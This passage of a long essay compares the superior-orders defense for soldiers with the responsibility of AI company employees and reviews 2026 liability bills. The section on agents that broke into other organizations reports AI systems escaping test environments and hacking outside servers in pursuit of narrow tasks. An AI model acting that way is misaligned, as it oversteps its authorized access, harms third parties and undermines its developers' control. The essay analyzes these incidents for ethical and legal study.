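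A soldier also cannot leave when he receives an order he objects to, even if he volunteered. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, argues that people who enlist risk becoming instruments of injustice, since they cannot predict which wars their government will order them to fight. He proposes letting soldiers refuse to fight in a particular war on moral grounds, on conditions that might include repaying some of the wages they earned in training. An at-will employee can already do something similar by giving up her job over a single project.

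Because an employee can leave, her decision to stay matters more than her decision to join. An engineer who joined a company to build translation software did not accept the risks of whatever it builds five years later. But she can consider those risks when the work changes and quit if she finds them unacceptable. A soldier in the middle of his term of service is much less free to leave.

The argument from discipline is about the institution's needs. As McMahan describes it in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), an army has to react quickly and much of the information behind its orders is secret, so it may do more good if subordinates defer to their superiors than if each acts on his own judgment. McMahan doubts that refusals would do as much damage as this suggests. Some Israeli soldiers refused to take part in the invasion of Lebanon in 1982, and another group refused to serve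 in the occupied territories twenty years later. He saw no apparent loss in the army's ability to defend the country.

Companies need unquestioning obedience even less than armies do, because a refusal usually loses them only time and money. There are exceptions. An engineer on call during a cyberattack should probably shut down the servers when told to and ask questions afterward. But companies develop and release AI models over months, and few instructions are that urgent.

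### An employment contract under Article 33

Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows the superior orders defense only for a person who was legally obliged to obey the superior who gave the order. An employee might seem to qualify, because an employment contract is legally binding and the article covers orders from civilian superiors.

The article requires only a general duty to obey the superior, and an employee arguably has one. Employees have to follow only lawful instructions, but the same is true of soldiers.

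A better objection is that an at-will employee can always escape the dilemma that the article was meant to address. Her employer can dismiss her for disobeying, but she can also end her duty to obey by resigning the same day. If that duty rests on punishment for disobedience, as Fin-Jasper Langmack's contribution to the symposium co-hosted by Armed Groups and International Law suggests, a court would probably find an ordinary employment contract insufficient. It might decide differently about a worker who is forbidden by wartime law to leave an arms factory, or a contractor who can be punished under military law.

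The answer would affect few people in practice, because employees would usually face charges as accessories, and the judges in the Al Hassan case denied accessories the defense.

A contract is also a promise, and promising to do a job gives a person a reason to do it, but that reason has limits. The philosophical blog post *Promises and Following Orders* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2013) denies that swearing to follow orders excuses soldiers or police officers who enforce unjust laws. Massimo Renzo's *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025) goes further, holding that a promise to commit a serious injustice creates no obligation at all, not even a weak one that other duties outweigh. An engineer's promise still gives her a reason to work on a project that she merely finds dull or badly planned.

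### Time, training and information

Soldiers practice obeying until they do it without thinking. *Defending the Indefensible* quotes a passage saying that even basic foot drill is meant "to instil instinctive obedience." Australian recruits also learn that they may refuse illegal orders, and the article points out that the two lessons fit together badly.

Employers do not drill their staff this way, but civilians also obey people in authority without being drilled. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a researcher told them to go on. Similar pressure may explain why an employee followed an instruction, but it is a weaker excuse if she had a week to think it over and could have talked to a friend or a lawyer.

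Extra time helps an employee only if she can find out what she needs to know. At a large company, an engineer who makes training faster may not know whether the resulting model could help someone design a pathogen. Another team tests for that, and the company may restrict the results. The engineer is probably not a biologist, so she might not understand them anyway. Expecting every employee to repeat the work of every specialist would be unreasonable, and this is the best reason for treating some employees as leniently as soldiers.

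In *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations* (2013), Michael Skerker, who teaches ethics at the US Naval Academy, examines this problem for both armies and businesses. He ties blame to whether a person could have refrained, what she intended and what she knew. He disagrees with the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who thinks that members share some accountability for whatever their group does, even if they knew nothing about it. Skerker's counterexample is an accountant who processes a corrupt deal when nothing in the figures he sees looks wrong. Skerker thinks only a very stern culture would blame the accountant.

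Skerker also defends people who are outvoted within their organization. The philosopher Seumas Miller holds that an executive who votes against a policy shares responsibility for it if it passes, because she agreed to accept the result of the vote. Skerker replies that she was trying to defeat the policy, and that fairness normally requires her to accept the result unless it is truly terrible. On this view, a safety reviewer who votes against releasing a model is not to blame for the release merely because she took part in the vote and lost. That seems right, but if she then helps prepare the release, she has contributed in another way and needs a different defense.

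Skerker is less lenient toward someone who learns that her organization is acting unjustly. He holds that she becomes culpable if she keeps contributing, and that others can fairly ask her to defend staying. He also treats members who share a harmful aim more like conspirators than like clerks, because they use the organization to get what they want. So if a project is wrong, an engineer who knows its purpose and badly wants it to succeed would bear more responsibility than a payroll clerk at the same company.

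Skerker's account fits AI companies imperfectly. He thinks that to be responsible, a low-ranking member has to know the specific action she is furthering, such as the bombing of a particular munitions plant, and not just that her organization carries out airstrikes. (He makes an exception if the general activity is itself immoral.) But it may be that nobody at an AI company can name the misuse or accident in advance. Employees may know only that some model might one day contribute to a disaster. Under a strict reading of Skerker's test, almost no employee would know enough to be responsible, including people who had studied the danger for years.

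### Estlund's jailer

An engineer may rely on her company's safety reviewers because she thinks they are probably right, or she may think they are wrong but accept that the decision is theirs to make. The second position is harder to defend. Estlund tries to defend it for soldiers in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007).

Estlund starts with a jailer named Jason, who has watched a trial on television and knows that the convicted man is innocent. The trial was fair, but the jurors made an honest mistake. Jason could let the prisoner escape without anyone realizing it was deliberate. Estlund thinks Jason may protest but should keep the man in jail, because a fair procedure designed to find the truth has settled the matter. Jason does not act wrongly by doing so, even though the conviction wrongs the prisoner. According to Estlund, a soldier in an unjust war can be in the same position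 if his government made an honest mistake after open public debate.

The procedure matters because someone in it is trying to get the right answer. Estlund asks what would change if citizens voted on whom to imprison for any reason they liked, such as getting rid of a business rival. The vote could be fair, and even the prisoner could take part, but Jason would have no reason to defer to the result because nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty. Even under a good procedure, the jailer should refuse an order that is far from what justice would allow, such as an order to torture a prisoner, whoever approved it. Estlund adds that soldiers in Nazi Germany had no good reason to think anyone was trying to ensure justice.

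A company's release review can resemble the trial. If qualified testers measure the danger, people who disagree get a hearing, and the reviewers can stop the release, an engineer who would have set the safety threshold slightly lower has some reason to accept the reviewers' decision. A meeting where executives pick a release date because a competitor is about to launch is more like the vote. The San Francisco engineer has even less reason to defer to the instruction to delete the four-day biological weapons test, because deleting it removes part of the procedure that could have justified deferring.

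### Whether a company has a state's authority

Estlund's jailer may defer to the court because it has legitimate authority as well as a sound procedure. Estlund notes that having a boss gives a mugger no such permission. The staff of a law-abiding company, unlike members of a gang, have good reason to let it decide which products to make. But the company's authority comes from its contracts with them, which do not bind the people its products might harm.

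Renzo thinks a soldier should presume that he must obey a legitimate state acting in good faith, unless he is justified in believing, with enough confidence, that it has made a mistake. Obedience is easier to justify when the victim is under the same authority. A wrongly convicted prisoner has a duty to accept the decisions of his own country's courts, but the people of an attacked country have no such duty toward the attacker. Renzo applies the same reasoning to a state that tells its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people across the border. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are in the position of those neighbors, because they never agreed to let the company decide for them and cannot vote out its board.

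In Renzo's account, people owe obedience mainly because states enforce the common rules that let them live together safely, and no AI company does that. In a later book, *The Moral Status of Combatants* (2020), Skerker bases the traditional ethics of soldiers on a universal duty to support just institutions, but nobody has a comparable duty to support a particular software firm. Estlund also wants open debate in which opponents can attack the case for war. A company usually conducts its review in private, among people it pays, and its investors may profit from a quick release.

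A public regulator could supply some of the missing authority if it examined a model and approved it. The absence of a law against the work could not supply that authority, because a legislature that has never considered a danger has not made an honest mistake about it.

McMahan thinks that even a democratic state lacks the authority Estlund says it has. He accepts that a jailer must not free an innocent prisoner, but he doubts that an executioner may kill one. He also argues that governments have no procedure for deciding on war that is as impartial as a trial. According to a Mises Daily review of a later book of his, he replied to Estlund that the United States has robust democratic institutions and still goes to war more often than any other democracy. In *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2007), McMahan says that smaller groups can also bind their members to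 collective decisions, but that no group can bind a member to do something seriously wrong. Since he thinks states generally give people stronger reasons to obey than other groups do, a company's claim to obedience must be weaker still.

McMahan's criticism of governments applies to some company decisions more than others. Whether a model helps people make a pathogen is a narrower question than whether a war is just, and a company can design a careful test for it. An engineer may therefore have better evidence for trusting her colleagues than a soldier has for trusting his government. But if she has good grounds to think they are wrong and outsiders may be badly hurt, her duty to go along is weaker than the soldier's.

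An engineer need not refuse every instruction she is unsure about. McMahan thinks a soldier who finds the arguments for and against a war evenly balanced should generally refuse to fight. He reasons that killing innocent people is worse than failing to save them, and that soldiers have more often been ordered into unjust wars than just ones. These reasons apply less well to an engineer, because most instructions at work are harmless and adding to an uncertain risk is not choosing to kill anyone. Renzo's advice suits her better. He thinks people should examine an authority's decisions more closely when it may be biased and a mistake could cause grave injustice. A company racing a competitor has an obvious source of bias, so she should at least ask to see the test results.

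### Less excuse and doing wrong

An employee usually has less excuse than a soldier for an equal wrong. Suppose a conscript and a chemical company's technician each load nerve gas onto a truck, knowing it will be used on a village. The conscript faces prison if he refuses, but the technician could have resigned. Unless someone threatened or deceived her, it is hard to see what defense she would have.

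Employees of AI companies can resign, have time to think about their careers and will not go to prison for turning down a job. These facts affect how much they are to blame if their work is wrong, but don't show that it is wrong. The same facts are true of nurses, and nobody concludes from them that nursing is wrong.

McMahan draws the same distinction for soldiers. He believes that most people who fight in unjust wars act wrongly, but that many have excuses, sometimes complete ones. An AI engineer could lack any such excuse but not need one, because they had done nothing wrong.

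The same mistake can also favor the company. If an engineer reasonably trusted a careful review that turned out to be wrong, she may be blameless, but the release was still dangerous. (Estlund makes a stronger claim about Jason, the jailer, who he thinks acts permissibly and needs no excuse.) Whether her work is wrong depends on how likely the harm is, what good the model does and what she adds to the danger, none of which depends on whether she is free to resign.

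## When the instructed work is dangerous but legal

All three historical rules on superior orders assume that the subordinate committed a crime, and they differ only on when the order excuses that person. An engineer who follows legal instructions has committed no crime for these rules to excuse, and there is no illegality for her to notice.

The Agent Orange suit also failed because there was no illegal act, and Grace Pierce's case against the drug company Ortho failed partly for that reason. When an engineer defends lawful work by saying "I was told to build it," she is answering a moral accusation, and the law of superior orders does not settle whether her answer is good.

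However, it can be hard to tell in advance whether work is lawful, because a legal activity can become a crime depending on how a person does it and what they know. A man may cut down a tree in his own garden, but if he knowingly drops it across a busy footpath and kills someone, he may be guilty of manslaughter. This problem arose in several AI companies' own tests in 2026.

### Agents that broke into other organizations

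In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that the system was seeking information held there for a task, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed similar incidents.

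Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

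The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorization. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. But nobody at these companies had told an agent to enter anyone else's network. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former official, thinks prosecutors would find it hard to attribute an agent's intent to the company, even if an agent can have intent.

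Part of the act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutors' office in Los Angeles, is less doubtful than Bailey. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

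Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap to senators in September. He suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

The substitution makes a large difference because American prosecutors can charge a company for an employee's crime through *respondeat superior* in its company-law sense. An AI agent cannot be convicted of anything, so it has no guilt for prosecutors to attribute to the company. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could commit acts for which a person would be prosecuted "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

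Ohm's comparison is less helpful for judging the engineers who set up the tests. If a human tester had broken into Hugging Face on his own initiative, the colleague who assigned him the exercise would not be guilty merely for assigning it. Prosecutors would have to prove what she knew or intended.

### Whether repetition amounts to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI and cybersecurity, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know this might happen. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju told Johnson, another one is "at a minimum knowing."

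This is persuasive about foreseeability but goes too far about knowledge. In criminal law, a person generally knows that a result will follow only if she is practically certain of it. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, or roughly one incident per 47,000 transcripts. An engineer who starts one more test under the same conditions can expect it to pass without a break-in, while an executive who approves another 141,000 should expect about three. The rate is crude because all three incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, but it suggests that the person who plans a testing program may know much more about its likely results than the person who runs a single test.

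Even the executive's near certainty might not count as criminal knowledge. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but people don't call this murder. Courts would consider what precautions the company took and whether the work was worth the risk.

The cause of the earlier incidents also matters. If a faulty connection was the whole problem, a company that repairs it has some reason to think the next test will be safe. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress that the configuration error was the best explanation, but later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to a security failure and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions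 to complete a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier publications. A model with these tendencies could cause trouble in a different environment with a different fault, which strengthens Kajunju's argument about foreseeability.

Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting the companies. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act." He did not think it should punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. The latter case describes misuse by outsiders and doesn't fit a model that breaks out of its developer's test. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Tucker reports that the FBI had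 announced no investigation by late September.

California instead brought a civil suit, which does not require proof of criminal intent. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but if they are true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

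### An engineer told to run a test on schedule

Suppose a company plans to test a new model's hacking skills on a Friday evening, to find out what the model can do before releasing it. A contractor built the test environment. The engineer in charge could confirm that the environment has no internet connection, but this would take two days, and her manager tells her to run the test on schedule. The environment does have a connection, and the model uses it to get into a hospital's computers. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the longer journey to another hospital.

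The death matters legally because homicide law, unlike the hacking statute, does not always require intent. Many American states punish reckless killing, and some punish killing by gross negligence. Both usually require a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless person knows about the risk, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice it through a gross departure from ordinary care. Less serious carelessness normally leads only to a civil claim for damages.

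If nobody at the company has heard of an agent leaving a test environment, and a reputable contractor has certified this one as sealed, the engineer has probably committed no crime, so she does not need her manager's instruction as an excuse. The patient's family might still sue the company, arguing that careful testers check for themselves. Since the disclosures of 2026, though, few people who run such tests could truthfully say they had never heard of the danger.

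Her position would be much worse if another model had got onto the internet from the same environment a month earlier, and she had read the incident report and knew that nobody had fixed the fault. She would be aware of the risk of a break-in, and the schedule would be a poor justification for taking it, because a two-day delay would have done little harm. A prosecutor would probably still have to prove that she was aware of a risk to life, which is harder, but a jury might infer this if she had read in the report that the earlier model had reached a hospital.

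An engineer who never opened the incident report, and so was unaware of the danger, might be negligent but could not be reckless. This distinction seems to reward engineers for not reading incident reports. American courts limit the problem by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as a form of knowledge, but that rule would not cover an engineer who was merely too busy to read the report.

What the manager tells her about the fault can matter more than the instruction itself. If he says that the contractor has repaired it, and she reasonably believes him, she has made a mistake of fact and is unlikely to be guilty of either kind of homicide. If he says, "I know about the fault, run it anyway," she is still aware of the risk, and he may be guilty as well.

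In a further version, the company has promised in its published safety framework that staff will check the isolation of every test environment, and the manager tells her to skip the check. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the instruction is now unlawful. But the law imposes civil penalties on the company, and the engineer commits no crime just by skipping the check. The breach would mainly serve as evidence, since the written promise shows that the company had recognized the risk, and courts often treat the breach of a safety rule as a sign of negligence.

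The instruction itself would be an order to commit a crime only if a legislature made it a crime to run an unchecked test. The engineer could then be guilty even if the agent stayed where it was and nobody died. That law would also let her plead superior orders in the full sense, though the plea would probably fail, since American courts give company employees no such defense.

### Manifest danger as a moral test

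The test of manifest illegality does not help when the work is lawful, but one could try a moral test of manifest danger instead. Under this test, an employee should refuse an instruction if any ordinary person with her training and information would see that following it would create a serious risk of grave harm to others without a good enough reason. If the danger would not have been obvious to such a person, others should not blame her for obeying.

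The test has some advantages. It does not depend on whether a legislature has addressed the problem, and it does not require a payroll clerk to understand biological weapons. It also gives a clear answer about the engineer who knew that the test environment was leaking, because any competent colleague would have told her to wait two days.

Much depends, however, on what counts as a "good enough reason." Surgeons and people who study deadly viruses do work that is manifestly dangerous, and much of it is worth doing. The Kafr Qasim judges could call an order to kill harmless villagers manifestly unlawful without weighing its benefits, but an engineer has to weigh a small chance of disaster against the value of the work. Conscientious people may disagree about the answer.

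An employee of an AI company is also less likely to feel the revulsion that might have warned a soldier. A border guard could see the man he was shooting at, whereas code that makes a model more dangerous may look exactly like code that makes it more useful.

Expert disagreement creates a further difficulty, as a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. The company had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, as "low." The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the previous rating as "very low." In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But they thought this was mainly because the models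 were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

The reviewers also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed about another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

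Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, is more alarmed. He told senators that the stakes will rise as AI becomes more powerful, while developers' ability to prevent misalignment seems likely to fall, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. His warning is mostly about future models, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's view of those of July 2026. But an engineer who improves today's models also helps build the next ones.

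If specialists with access to internal documents agree on the rating but disagree about how far to trust it, the danger of ordinary work at such a company is not manifest. A manifest danger test would therefore excuse nearly everyone who does that work. This is too generous, and Mark Osiel makes the same complaint about manifest illegality. If half the engineers who inspect a bridge think it may collapse, the danger is not obvious to everyone, but a bus driver who has heard their opinions should not take passengers across.

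Manifest danger is therefore more useful as a minimum standard for responsibility than as its limit. An employee who goes ahead when the danger is plain has no good answer to the people she harms. When the danger is serious but disputed, it is still fair to ask whether she read the available evidence, raised her doubts with someone who could act on them, and had a reason to go ahead besides the instruction. The answers will sometimes favor her. For example, an engineer who has read METR's review and takes seriously its agreement that the risk is low is not being careless.

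This broader test would be too vague for a criminal law, since an engineer could not know in advance how much doubt required her to stop. People can accept more vagueness in a moral test because nobody goes to prison for failing it.

### Why later laws cannot reach back

Legislators could write a clearer rule, and members of Congress have proposed several bills on developers' liability. But a new criminal law could not punish an engineer for lawful work she did before the law took effect. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from punishing an act that was not a crime when the person did it, and the European Convention on Human Rights and the Rome Statute contain similar rules. People cannot obey a law that does not exist yet, and without this protection a new government could imprison its opponents for things that everyone had thought legal.

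The protection has limits. In the United States, it covers punishment but not every kind of civil liability. A 1980 law made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste, including waste they had dumped legally years before, and courts upheld it. An engineer who continues the same work after a new criminal law takes effect can be prosecuted for what she does from then on. Judges may also decide that the earlier conduct was never lawful, as German courts did with the border guards. And if the engineer's Friday test was already manslaughter under the law of the time, the lack of a special AI statute does not protect her.

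People can deserve moral blame for something legal, because most wrongs do not depend on a statute. A factory manager who knew in 1930 that dust was destroying his workers' lungs, and hid their X-rays from them, wronged them whether or not any law required him to show them. The workers could reasonably blame him even if no court could punish him. The case against retroactive punishment depends largely on giving people fair warning of what the state may do to them. That does not excuse the manager from blame, because he could know he was deceiving sick people without any warning from the state.

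Blame should still depend on what a person knew, or could reasonably have found out, when she acted. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If a model that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk later caused a catastrophe, an engineer who had reasonably relied on their judgment would not be to blame. The engineer who knowingly ran a test in a leaking environment would be to blame even if the agent never left it.

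## Proposals to make individuals at AI developers liable, 2024 to 2026

Few existing laws make it a crime to build dangerous AI. Since 2024, American legislators and campaigners have proposed several laws that would create new liability. Most would make companies pay for harm their AI causes. Some would make executives liable, and one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, could send ordinary engineers to prison. Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December 2026. Any still unpassed when its two-year term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

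### A signature under penalty of perjury

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to set safety rules for developers of the largest AI models, in February 2024. Early drafts required each company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly certification under penalty of perjury that the company was following the rules. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

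Critics warned that founders could go to prison for misjudging a model. Supporters replied that perjury covers lies, not mistakes, which was mostly right. But California law treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as if the person knew it was false, so an officer who signed without checking would have risked a perjury charge.

Under the clause, only the officer who swore that the company had complied could have committed perjury, not an engineer who skipped a test because her manager told her to. Congress had used the same method in 2002, after the WorldCom fraud, when it made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' financial reports. A knowingly false certification carries up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if it is willful.

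Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53, which California passed a year later, also has only civil penalties, and the company pays them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban would cover any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that is able to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff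 and rules in place. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

As Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

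*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for persons who try to violate or get around the ban or the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that this maximum would apply only "in some cases." Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," or forced dissolution. The bill seems to reach ordinary staff, because the summary does not limit "persons" to executives and an engineer develops a system in the ordinary sense of the word. General federal law also punishes anyone who knowingly helps with a crime as if she had committed it herself.

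Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to improve a tool that lets a model design and run its own training experiments, and the engineer knows that the tool already saves her team weeks of work. If she goes ahead, she is at least aware of a substantial risk that the model has a prohibited trait, even if she doubts that it will ever lead to superintelligence.

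Neither the sponsors' summary nor Schlangen's article mentions a rule on superior orders. Without such a rule, ordinary federal criminal law would apply. The manager's instruction would not be a defense, though a judge could give the engineer a shorter sentence for playing a minor role.

The pause would be much easier to obey than the ban. Companies track how much computing they use, so staff would usually know whether a training run was over the limit. An order to continue such a run during the pause would be close to manifestly unlawful. The ban depends on whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, which is harder to judge, and developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

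Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal statute does set that maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program, but the main ban, in the Atomic Energy Act, sets a minimum of 25 years. The ban covers anyone who "knowingly" participates in developing an atomic weapon, so it too can apply to a technician as well as a director.

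But the Atomic Energy Act's ban on nuclear weapons work requires knowledge, while recklessness would be enough under the AI bill. The Act also defines a weapon by its purpose, which the people building one would normally know, whereas the AI bill defines a banned system by what it can do, which may surprise its developers. The nuclear comparison therefore supports punishing staff who knowingly join a prohibited project more than punishing those who misjudge a model's abilities.

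Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors had said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI," which is almost exactly the first trait on the list. The sponsors could reply that they want to stop such systems. That would answer the complaint that the ban is too broad, but not that it is unclear, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

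Congress has banned things by their features before. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban covered some guns by name and others by listed features, such as a folding stock. But gun owners could see whether a rifle had a folding stock, and they could keep guns they already owned. A fairer version of the AI bill would have the new department publish a test and a threshold for each trait, and would punish only conduct after publication.

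Some of the people the bill could send to prison support it. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it, and that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November 2026 Casar said he wanted the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" that only restricts AI from improving itself. Such a bill would need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term the current text uses once without defining it.

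### Bills aimed mainly at companies

In late September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill on AI agents that hack into computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley also said it would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill by 1 October.

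Hawley told a hearing that "the people who made it" should be responsible for a harmful agent, but the developers he proposed to hold liable are firms. Graham says the bill also covers "operators" of agents. If a company tests its own agent, a court might have to decide whether the operator is the company or the engineer who started the agent. A sentence in the bill could settle this in advance.

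The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would fall on the company, and an engineer who set up a test would not become liable merely because the model escaped from it.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, offers state legislatures the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* as a model bill, which has no force until a legislature adopts it. The bill would impose strict civil liability, so victims could claim damages without proving that anyone was careless. It covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously.

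The model bill mainly targets the company, but it could also make some executives liable. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Passive investors and board members without such authority are exempt. Each developer is liable for the full damages, so a chief executive who runs the training program could apparently owe the victims the whole amount. The bill does not prevent the company from paying on the executive's behalf.

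The bill should be clearer about whether an engineer can be a "developer". It defines a developer as a person that "conducted or directed" a very large training run and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. Read literally, this could describe the engineer who launches the run. A court would probably apply the definition to the company, since the bill's findings refer to a small number of actors who benefit commercially, but the drafters could easily exclude employees expressly.

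Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, opposed SB 1047 because he thought it wrong to blame the maker of a general technology for how others use it. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes his comparison with an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. This is a reasonable objection to strict liability for misuse by customers, but a weak one to Hawley's bill where an agent breaks out of its developer's own test, since no customer is involved.

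An Illinois bill takes the opposite approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, would protect developers from liability for harms on a similar scale. A developer would qualify if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. People harmed by a qualifying developer's negligence would have no claim against the company.

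The Illinois bill could leave employees more exposed to lawsuits than their employer. Under American agency law, an employee is liable for her own negligence even when her employer is liable too. If the bill protected the company but not its employees, a victim's family might be able to sue only the engineer who made the mistake. She could argue that she is also a "developer," which the bill defines as a "person or organization" that has trained a frontier model. The legislature would do better to protect employees expressly, since it is unlikely to have intended this result.

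### Officers or all staff

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues for making executives at AI developers personally liable. Executives decide whether to train and release a model, gain most from it and can order more tests. Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who cofounded a company selling hair-growth supplements, would hold leaders responsible if they knowingly release a dangerous system, ignore their safety teams or hide problems from regulators. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 called for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026).

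Critics of personal liability say it would stifle innovation. Tsetis replies that being legally responsible for his supplements helped him win customers' trust. His example is only partly relevant, because courts can convict an officer under food and drug law even if the officer did not know of the violation, while Tsetis would punish AI executives only for what they knew.

A law covering all staff carries a greater risk of scapegoating than one limited to officers. Prosecutors charge the people they can identify and arrest, and Volkswagen's Oliver Schmidt may have received a longer sentence because his superiors were in Germany. But under the narrower law, an engineer could secretly disable a safeguard without committing the new offense. A company could also give the responsible title to someone with little power.

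The SB 1047 method reduces the first problem by putting a senior person's name on the decision. Officers may respond by asking their subordinates to sign certificates too, as many companies did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This can shift blame to the subordinates, but it also gives an engineer a chance to refuse to sign. A sensible law would require a senior officer to certify each major release and punish other staff only for knowingly helping to break the law.

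### Knowledge or carelessness

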